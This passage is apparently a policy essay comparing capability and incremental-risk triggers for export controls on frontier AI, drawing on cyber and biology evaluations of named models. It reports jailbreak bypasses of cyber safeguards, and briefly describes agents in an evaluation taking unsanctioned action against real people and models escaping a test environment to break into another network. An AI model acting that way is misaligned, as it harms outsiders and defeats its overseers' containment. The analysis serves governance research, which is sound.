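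If a test counts what a model can do with tools, testers must also separate the model's contribution from the tools'. Suppose a model connected to a fuzzer finds 40 flaws in a program, and the fuzzer alone finds 38. Reporting that the model can find 40 flaws with tools would be true but misleading. Testers can avoid this by also running the tools without the model. This comparison is much smaller than the one an incremental-risk trigger needs, because it covers only the tools in the test, not everything an attacker might have.

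### One model, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but perform very differently on tests of skills such as writing exploits. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Anthropic's older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers pass cyber requests to that model. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 in a mode that blocked those requests outright, it made no progress on the cyber tasks.

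Suppose a government had set its cyber threshold above Opus 4.8 and a little below Mythos 5. The result would depend on what officials chose to test:

| What officials test | Cyber ability they find | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying model, as in Mythos 5 | Far above Opus 4.8 | Yes |
| Fable 5 as sold, with cyber requests passed to Opus 4.8 | About the same as Opus 4.8 | No |
| Fable 5 with cyber requests blocked | None on the test tasks | No |
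| Fable 5 after a universal jailbreak of its cyber safeguards | Probably close to Mythos 5 | Probably |

The last row is hypothetical, since Anthropic maintained in June that nobody had found such a jailbreak. It matters because nobody tried to bypass the safeguards in the tests where Fable 5 made no progress. Officials who test a product must therefore decide how hard to attack it, which is the problem of elicitation again. Fable 5 complied with none of the single requests for help with cyberattacks that an outside partner of Anthropic tried, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, but Amazon's researchers still found a bypass.

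At the launch, Anthropic also planned to offer selected biologists another version, without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards. A government that tests products might find that this version met its biology threshold but not its cyber threshold, while the version for cyber defenders gave the opposite result. It would have to test every configuration, and test again whenever the developer adjusted a classifier.

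Testing the underlying model avoids this. It also covers dangers that safeguards in a hosted product cannot prevent, such as theft of the weights. It is the only sensible choice for an open-weight model because, as Google points out, anyone with the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. On this view, Lutnick was right to treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike on 12 June, since they share one underlying model. Letting approved organisations have Mythos 5 first would also make sense, as a decision about who could be trusted with that model.

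The drawback is that a model then comes under control regardless of its safeguards. If control means a ban, a developer gains nothing by working for months on classifiers, and the public loses a product that gives attackers no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does, as long as its safeguards hold. Anthropic relied on the difference safeguards make when it maintained in June that Mythos 5 had unique offensive capabilities and Fable 5 did not, claims that can both be true even though the two share the same weights.

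OpenAI deals with the difficulty by applying the threshold to the model and judging the safeguards separately. Under its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released Astra broadly on 3 September, two days after placing it at the Critical level. The test results it had published to support that rating came from a version with special access for cyber defence work, not from the default product. A government could do the same, using the underlying model to decide whether the trigger is met and the safeguards to decide which restriction follows. This seems better than testing only the product, provided the restrictions are graded and officials can judge the safeguards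 for themselves.

### Compute thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability trigger is easy to confuse with a compute threshold, which applies to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold at 10^25 operations. More training computation has tended to produce more capable models, and developers can measure and forecast it before they have a finished model to test. But it is only a proxy for capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy for risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes the two kinds of threshold and suggests using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

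A compute threshold cannot distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, because one training process produced both. It also doesn't measure what happens after training. The small Qwen model that matched larger ones by working longer on each problem would still have a low training compute total.

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. Other industries have long used them. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For AI, Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that a system must not raise the probability of a certain amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. This rule is effectively an incremental-risk trigger because it limits an increase in risk.

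A risk threshold could instead limit total risk, R(A with m) in the earlier formula. That would be an awkward way to decide which models to control, because if existing tools had already pushed total risk past the limit, every new model would meet the trigger, even one that added no risk.

Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as ideal in theory because they refer directly to the harm society wants to avoid. But they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide individual cases. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

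Suppose, for example, that a government will accept at most a 1% chance a year that someone releases a dangerous pathogen with a model's help, and analysts expect 20 groups to try that year. Each attempt can then have at most about a 0.05% chance of success. Officials would set the capability threshold at the level of biological skill at which a model would bring attempts to that success rate. If analysts expected only two groups to try, the limit would be about 0.5% per attempt, and the threshold could be higher.

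The number of attackers, their existing tools and the state of defences all affect where the threshold belongs. Officials consider these factors when they set it, and afterwards testers need only measure the model. This simplifies individual decisions, but the threshold becomes out of date if those conditions change and nobody revises it. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. Thresholds set this way can be too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may have strengthened its defences.

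### The thresholds companies use

Some thresholds in current company policies are fixed levels, while others compare a model with existing tools. OpenAI's highest cyber tier is a fixed level, so a model that could break into hardened systems unaided would reach it even if five rivals had already released models with the same ability. But OpenAI's reason for having a Critical level is partly comparative. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the company defines Critical capabilities in general as those that bring a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with "no ready precedent". The rivals' models would already have set a precedent, yet the cyber wording would still apply. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*, so the wording may change.

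The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July also sets a fixed level for AI that automates AI research. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic will also consider the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed and such automation is probably the cause. This second test compares progress with past rates, but not with the tools that other people have. The policy's table of thresholds has none for cyberattacks, although the dispute over Fable 5 a few weeks earlier had centred on hacking ability.

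For biological weapons, both companies compare the model with a baseline. OpenAI's middle tier covers a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, relative to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covers a model that lets a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists worldwide. In a footnote, Anthropic illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Both baselines are fixed, so these thresholds work as capability triggers.

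Google defines its misuse thresholds relative to a world without generative AI, which is also a fixed baseline. But when it decides whether to release a model that has reached a threshold, it compares the model with those already available. Google reasons that if another company's public model is similarly capable and has few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. A rival's weak safeguards can therefore lower the protection Google requires of itself, even though its model still meets the threshold. Anthropic allows a similar argument, but if it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, as well as the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

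## What evidence each test needs and who can produce it

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic one day after Amazon's chief executive phoned the Treasury Secretary. Officials working that fast can get only some kinds of evidence. To show that a model has a capability, testers need only that model, a set of tests and enough successes to rule out luck. Showing that it adds to what rival tools already offer also requires running the same tests on every rival tool the adversary might use, so eight rivals would mean nine times as much testing. If the harm depends on what people manage to do with a tool, the tests may also need human participants.

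Clearing a model under a capability trigger is slow, because showing that it lacks a capability takes thorough elicitation. Under an incremental-risk trigger, a developer can show that a capability is not new by pointing to a single existing tool that has it. Evidence for releasing a model is therefore easier to get under an incremental-risk trigger, although evidence for restricting one is easier to get under a capability trigger.

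The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asked for both kinds of evidence in their letter, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published. In their fourth question, they asked him to explain the technical evaluations behind the order and to name the agencies, contractors and outside evaluators who took part. In the fifth, they asked whether other models had the same capability and requested the results of any comparison. Whether other models had it depends on what the "capability of concern" was, because finding a known flaw, finding an unknown one, writing code to exploit a flaw and carrying an attack through a whole network are separate skills, and models rank differently on them.

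### The tests Anthropic published on 30 June

Anthropic answered a narrow version of the fifth question by checking whether less capable models could identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all could. Anthropic reported that every model it tried could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. The eight it named were Kimi K2.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and five of its own models, from Claude Haiku 4.5 up to Opus 4.8.

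Anthropic ran these tests itself while it was trying to get the controls lifted. It announced the results without prompts, numbers of attempts or success rates. A model can be said to "identify" a flaw whether it finds it every time or once in fifty attempts, but a model that finds it every time is much more useful to an attacker. Officials could have checked the claim fairly easily, since they had Amazon's report and most of the models were on public sale.

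Katie Moussouris's account of the report helps explain why so many models succeeded. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model on open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* reports that she emphasised the work had found no new vulnerabilities in real code.

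Known and planted flaws make good test material because researchers can check the answers. But such a test may be too easy, particularly if the models' training data described the catalogued flaws. When even a small model like Haiku 4.5 can match the result, the test shows that this output was ordinary, but not how much more the same bypass could have drawn from Fable 5 on a harder target.

Moussouris knows export controls well and sits on one of the Commerce Department's technical advisory committees. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), but Anthropic chose her as a reader, and she was campaigning to have the controls lifted. By her own account, she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper, and colleagues who signed the open letter with her had not. Her review is useful evidence about what the researchers tested, but it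 is one person's reading.

The Commerce Department has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and it covers how hard the safeguards are to get past. It doesn't address whether an adversary who got past them would gain anything new.

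Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, testified to Congress in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that CAISI handled assessments. If CAISI did consider the safeguards that strong, and its assessment still supported the order, it presumably saw the danger in the underlying model. Kessler also confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review, which this kind of letter does not require. No other department therefore had a formal duty to check the evidence.

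In the tests of 30 June, Anthropic compared only what the bypass had produced, so the results reveal almost nothing about the underlying model. Anthropic ranked Mythos 5 above every other model at hacking, but its published figures mostly compare Mythos 5 with its own earlier models. On CyScenarioBench, the firm Irregular's test of complete attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Opus 4.8 in 16.6%. This is a rise in capability, but an official applying an incremental-risk trigger would also need scores for rivals' models.

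### Government comparisons of Mythos-class models

Government institutes have published such comparisons for Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

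AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a version saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed the attack in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 did so in three. Mythos Preview was therefore either level with GPT-5.5 or twice as successful, depending on which checkpoint an official looked at. Ten attempts is a small sample, and two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it even once.

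CAISI put several models through the same tests in July, when it assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Two of the tests measured hacking skills. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and awards credit for how powerful an exploit it can build from each. CTF-Archive is a set of difficult security puzzles. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these scores:

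| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% | 39.3% |

Mythos Preview scores 16.5 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, which tests building exploits, and about five points lower on the CTF-Archive puzzles, though the second gap could be due to chance. If officials compared it with GPT-5.5, it would probably meet an incremental-risk trigger based on ExploitBench and would not meet one based on CTF-Archive. It is far ahead of GLM-5.2 on both tests. Whether a model meets a capability trigger also depends on the test. With a threshold of 60%, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would both meet the trigger on CTF-Archive, and no model would meet it on ExploitBench.

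CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that signatories of the open letter supporting Anthropic believed the government had justified the order by citing a unique "uplift" from Fable 5. They replied that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". CAISI's puzzle scores support that claim, but its ExploitBench scores do not.

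The research group Epoch AI had found much the same split on 11 June, the day before the order. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them about building exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Epoch AI attributed much of the public disagreement about Mythos to the two checkpoints and to older tests on which the best models already scored near the maximum.

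Epoch AI had much weaker evidence of an advance in finding flaws, which was most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. It knew of no public test hard enough to separate the best models. It found that the number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations rose after Mythos Preview appeared, to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws matter.

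An official who read this on 12 June would have had a fair comparison for the underlying model within hours. Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests, so most of the earlier model's results would have applied to it too. The evidence favoured treating Mythos 5 as a real advance in exploiting flaws, but gave much less support for treating it as an advance in finding known ones.

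The institutes could produce these results because developers cooperated. CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, though the refusals trained into the models remained. A researcher who bought ordinary access to Fable 5 would mostly have measured its classifiers rather than the model's capabilities. Testing an open-weight model requires no permission, so CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers.

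Testing models this way is also risky. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation in July 2026 in which AI agents with open internet access and some safety filters disabled took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the same month, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. An incremental finding requires more such tests than a capability finding, so it exposes outsiders to more risk unless the testers contain the models properly.

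The simulated networks would be unrealistic even with better containment. AISI's have no active defenders, and models face no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. This is a serious gap for a capability trigger such as OpenAI's Critical level, which refers to hardened targets. It matters less for ranking models, provided that defences would hinder them all to a similar degree.

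### How fast a comparison can be done

CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. If it had started a similar study of Fable 5 on 12 June, the results would have arrived after the department lifted the controls. But a smaller comparison can be much quicker. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week later.

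On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never built an exploit that let an attacker run code of their choice on the target, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Moonshot planned to publish the weights within days, so officials who asked only whether an open-weight model could carry out such an attack would soon be able to answer yes. If they asked how reliably it could do so, they would still find the leading models far ahead.

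A quick comparison is less precise. UK AISI and CAISI based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, and labelled the results preliminary. They also scored GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The difference may come from how they ran the test. A government that treated a two-point gain as material could find one between two measurements of the same model.

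### The trial with 153 novices

A model can attack a simulated network by itself, but making a virus takes a person in a laboratory. The most direct way to measure what a model adds is to give it to some people and not to others. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people).

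For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked four hours a day in a real laboratory without technical instruction. They had five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers turned off. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

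Hong and colleagues' main outcome was completion of all three central tasks (cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production). Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them, which was not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest lead was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached that step.

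After seeing these results, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI help multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely to succeed) to 2.62 (more than two and a half times as likely). If a government had set its trigger at a doubling of success, it could not have determined from this trial whether these models met it.

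The result is so uncertain because very few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The null result is therefore stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. Most of it took place before GPT-5 came out. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which limited their help with the assembly task, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised systems make fewer such errors. Users may also get better at using the models. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The researchers caution against using their results as a worst-case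 estimate. They also tested only novices, whereas Anthropic was mainly concerned about well-resourced attackers using Mythos 5 without safeguards.

The trial is also limited as evidence for an incremental-risk trigger because its control group had no AI, so it measured what the models of 2025 added to the internet. To measure what a new model adds to existing ones, researchers would have to give the control group the best open-weight model. The difference between two groups with AI would probably be smaller, and detecting a small difference takes many more participants. If 7% of the control group and 14% of the group with the new model succeeded, a trial would need about 300 people in each group, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

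An official who has only days to decide cannot commission such a trial. Hong and colleagues published theirs in February 2026, about six months after the last session. An agency has to rely on old trials or on written tests of biological knowledge. Written tests are quick but may mislead, since the models in Hong's trial had scored well on such tests and still gave novices little measurable help.

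### The argument from ease of administration

Hoefer expects a "quiet institutional gravity" to draw officials towards a capability trigger because it is convenient. For a single finding, a capability trigger is easier to apply. To establish that Fable 5 can find and exploit flaws, officials need to test only Fable 5. They don't need to know what Z.ai released last week or what a foreign intelligence service keeps in its private collection, which no public test can measure.

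The cost of running extra tests is a weaker reason. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full-length attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. At the higher price, ten attempts with each of eight rival models would cost $6,800. Hiring staff and building the tests cost far more, but an agency needs to do both for a capability finding too.

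An agency can also test rival models in advance. Once it has their scores on file, it only needs to test the new model, as it would under a capability trigger. But it has to keep those scores current by running the older models on each new test. AISI, for example, began developing harder tests after Mythos Preview succeeded every time on its six longest tasks of individual hacking skills, even under a tight limit on computing. Older models may also need retesting when someone finds a better way of using them.

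The scores also have to measure the specific danger in question. CAISI estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the American frontier by about eight months overall, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports. But on AISI's tests of individual hacking skills, the model performed like one released only five months before it. An official who used the overall estimate to judge hacking risk would have overestimated how much a new American model added to that risk.

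For hacking, CAISI and AISI already do much of the comparative work that Hoefer doubts agencies can manage. The comparison is harder in biology, but a capability trigger may be no easier to apply there. A threshold based on a test score needs only the test, but OpenAI and Anthropic define some of their biological thresholds by how much a model helps people. A government that borrowed such wording would need trials or guesses under either trigger.

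The evidence for an institutional pull is mixed. CAISI and AISI present many of their results as comparisons, often as the number of months by which one model trails another, so testing bodies do not seem to have drifted towards judging models in isolation. The official who told Axios that other models had not passed Mythos's bar was also making a comparison. But Lutnick issued the order within about a day, with no interagency review, and his letter named no capability and no rival model. Hoefer's argument is most persuasive for decisions like this one, which officials make before anyone has assembled a comparison. Officials have less reason to decide without a comparison if a current one is already on file.

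Swift (2026) reports in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler told Congress the temporary controls were a step towards objective, government-wide standards. On 3 August five U.S. senators were still asking what those standards were (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked how the administration would distinguish isolated jailbreaks and fixable vulnerabilities from capabilities that create unacceptable risk, and whether independent experts could take part in benchmarking. Including those experts will be difficult if the government keeps its benchmark classified.

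The senators also asked for consistent treatment of developers with comparable capabilities, much as the House members had asked whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard. This request considerably weakens the argument that a capability trigger is easier to apply. An agency can restrict one model under a capability trigger after testing only that model, but to apply the trigger evenly, it has to test every other model that might meet the threshold, including GPT-5.5 and the models Google and Meta sell. That is most of the testing an incremental-risk trigger requires. The rest is testing foreign models and other tools that the government cannot restrict, and CAISI already tests some of those.

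## How many models each trigger would catch

Hoefer's claim that a capability trigger is "potentially far broader" is true by logic in one simple case. Suppose officials care about a single capability k at a single level T, and count a model as a material addition only if it puts that level within an adversary's reach for the first time. A model m then meets the capability trigger if

L(m, k) ≥ T

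and the incremental-risk trigger if

L(m, k) ≥ T, and L(a, k) < T for every tool a in the baseline A.

Both triggers require a model to reach T, but the incremental-risk trigger also requires that no existing tool has already done so. A capability trigger therefore catches every model that an incremental-risk trigger catches, plus any model that reaches T after an existing tool has. The number of these additional models is an empirical question. On the day the first model reaches T there are none, so the two triggers catch the same models.

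### Models that only an incremental-risk trigger catches

A capability trigger covers only the abilities on its list. Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the EU's code of practice narrows systemic risk to four kinds: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. For example, a new model might be able to identify and track every member of a banned political party from public photographs and posts, which no earlier tool could do. This would greatly increase what a repressive government's police could do. A capability trigger limited to those four risks would miss the model, but an incremental-risk trigger would catch it because it covers anything an adversary could do.

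This advantage is smaller in practice, since no agency can run a before-and-after comparison for an abuse it has not imagined. But once somebody notices the danger, officials with an incremental-risk trigger can act immediately, while those with a list must amend it first. An incremental-risk trigger can also catch a model that stays below T but complements existing tools.

A rising frontier affects the count more. Outside the simple case, a leading model can still go materially beyond existing tools long after every serious competitor has passed T.

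A capability trigger with a low threshold can catch far more models than an incremental-risk trigger, but one with a high threshold can catch fewer. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list six models' October scores on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity ability: GPT-5.4 at 157, the open-weight GLM-5.3 at 160, GPT-5.5 at 162, Mythos Preview at 165, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 171. If officials took GLM-5.3 as the baseline and treated a four-point lead over it as material, an incremental-risk trigger would catch Mythos Preview, Opus 5.5 and Astra. A capability trigger would catch all six models if set at 155, but only Opus 5.5 and Astra if set at 170. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores come from only a few tests, but the general comparison doesn't depend on exact scores.

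### An example over 24 months

The counts also change over time. In an invented example covering 24 months, four developers each release a hosted model every three months from month 0 to month 21, which makes eight rounds and 32 models. All 32 have the same dangerous ability, slightly above the government's threshold. In month 7, a foreign developer beyond the government's reach publishes an open-weight model with that ability too. Officials completely prevent adversaries from accessing controlled models, and they review every earlier decision whenever the baseline changes.

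Under a capability trigger, all 32 models come under control and stay there.

Under an incremental-risk trigger, officials restrict all four models in month 0 because each offers adversaries something new. Adversaries cannot get these models, so none of them enters the baseline. The models of months 3 and 6 therefore add as much as the first four did, and officials restrict them too, for a total of 12. The open-weight model then gives everyone the ability, so officials lift the restrictions on those 12 models and never restrict the 20 later ones.

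The difference is larger when measured in model-months, where one model-month is one model under control for one month. By month 24, the capability trigger produces 432 model-months of control and the incremental-risk trigger produces 48.

Now suppose that each round is materially better than the one before, and that open-weight models always match a round seven months after its release. Every new model is ahead of the baseline at release, so the incremental-risk trigger catches all 32, as the capability trigger does. But under the incremental-risk trigger, control of each model ends after seven months, and by month 24 only the eight most recent are still controlled.

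| Trigger and assumption | Models ever under control | Under control at month 24 | Model-months of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trigger | 32 | 32 | 432 |
| Incremental-risk trigger, all models equal | 12 | 0 | 48 |
| Incremental-risk trigger, each round better | 32 | 8 | 204 |
| Incremental-risk trigger, all models equal, one let through in month 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hoefer expects an incremental-risk approach to keep controls "relatively rare", which fits the case where new models only match existing ones. If each round of models is better than the last, the same approach puts every flagship release under control for its first seven months. The leading developers might see little difference between the two triggers, since they would need a licence for each new model under either. The choice of trigger would matter much more to a company selling last year's level of ability, which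 would need a licence only under the capability-based one.

The table's last row shows how much the baseline depends on earlier decisions. Suppose testers do a poor job on one of the first four models, and officials let it through. The other three models of month 0 and the 28 equal models that follow then add nothing to what adversaries can already do, so a single mistake changes the count from 12 to zero. Officials who discover the mistake can still withdraw the model and bring the others back under control if the developer hosts it, but not if the developer has published the weights. A mistake of this kind does less damage when each round of models is better than the last, because it exempts only the four models of month 0 from control.

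Each of the four developers would therefore benefit if a rival's equally capable model passed review first. A developer could also exempt its later models from control by publishing the weights of an early one before officials had assessed it.

The open-weight model from month 7 matters for the same reason. If its developer had been within the government's reach, an incremental-risk trigger would have caught that model too, because it was the first to make the ability available to everyone. The baseline would then never have risen, and both triggers would have caught the same 33 models. The whole difference between 32 and 12 in the example comes from one model that the government could not control.

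### How far behind open-weight models are

The seven-month figure is the upper end of an estimate from Epoch AI, which found in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored about as well on Epoch's cybersecurity index as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The lag in overall ability is shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked at the best open-weight model on 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and found that a publicly available closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier, or about three months.

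The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so an agency would get a lower figure by measuring just after such a release than just before it. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

In the example with equal models, an incremental-risk trigger would catch four models instead of 12 if the lag were 64 days. AISI put the lag for cyber abilities at four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The trigger would catch eight models with a four-month lag and 16 with a ten-month lag. A shorter lag therefore means that an incremental-risk trigger catches considerably fewer models, but it doesn't change how many a capability trigger catches.

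A model's overall lag can understate or overstate its lag at hacking, which can mislead officials. Raschka puts Kimi K3 only 95 days behind at its release, although UK AISI and CAISI found it well behind at hacking. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, judging its overall ability similar to that of a model from December 2025 and its cyber ability similar to that of one from February 2026. The measured lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see, and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Officials who relied on public benchmarks would free controlled models too soon.

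Even for a model as well studied as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, people disagree about when open-weight models caught up. On 26 June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had already closed the gap. That was premature for building exploits, where GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview in CAISI's tests. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in an Anthropic post, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, that similarly capable models "have now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Epoch AI's index still placed GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview in October. An agency with an incremental-risk trigger could have cited Uren to lift controls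 on Mythos Preview in June, the Anthropic post to lift them in September, or Epoch AI's index to keep them in place.

### What falling costs do to the count

The cost of a given level of ability is also falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill fell by a factor of about 13 each year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

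A fixed capability threshold will therefore catch more and more ordinary products, because a level that only a flagship model can reach one year may be within reach of a cheap model the next. The same thing has begun to happen with compute thresholds. According to Maldonado, no model on the market had crossed 10^26 operations when the Biden administration adopted that threshold in 2023. Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado would have officials keep updating a capability-based definition so that it still covers only a few models. Raising T would reduce the count, but it would also exempt older models that are as dangerous as before, whether or not adversaries can get the same ability elsewhere.

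Falling costs can also make an incremental-risk trigger catch more models, if the baseline includes what an attack costs. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls fastest at first, by 66% a quarter. An agency that treated a halving of an attacker's costs as material might have to restrict the expensive model that first reached a level and, soon after, a cheap model that only matched it. Roodman and Bye suggest that the price starts high because companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level. If so, the seven months of control in the example would come when a model earns its developer the most.

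These figures may exaggerate what an attacker saves. None of the five benchmarks measures hacking, and an attacker has to pay for failed attempts as well as the one that works. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) found that prices adjusted for quality roughly halved each year, a far slower fall than Roodman and Bye found, and that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. Newer models use more tokens (the units of text that companies charge for), which cancelled out the lower price of each token. The most useful figures for an agency would be the prices of specific attacks. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for about $1,000 each from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

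### How Moonshot kept Kimi K3.1 Pro below a line

So far the example has treated the developers' models as fixed, but a developer who knows the threshold can design a model to stay under it. Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, although no government had set it a threshold. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training before it published the weights. Moonshot then compared several models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

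| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
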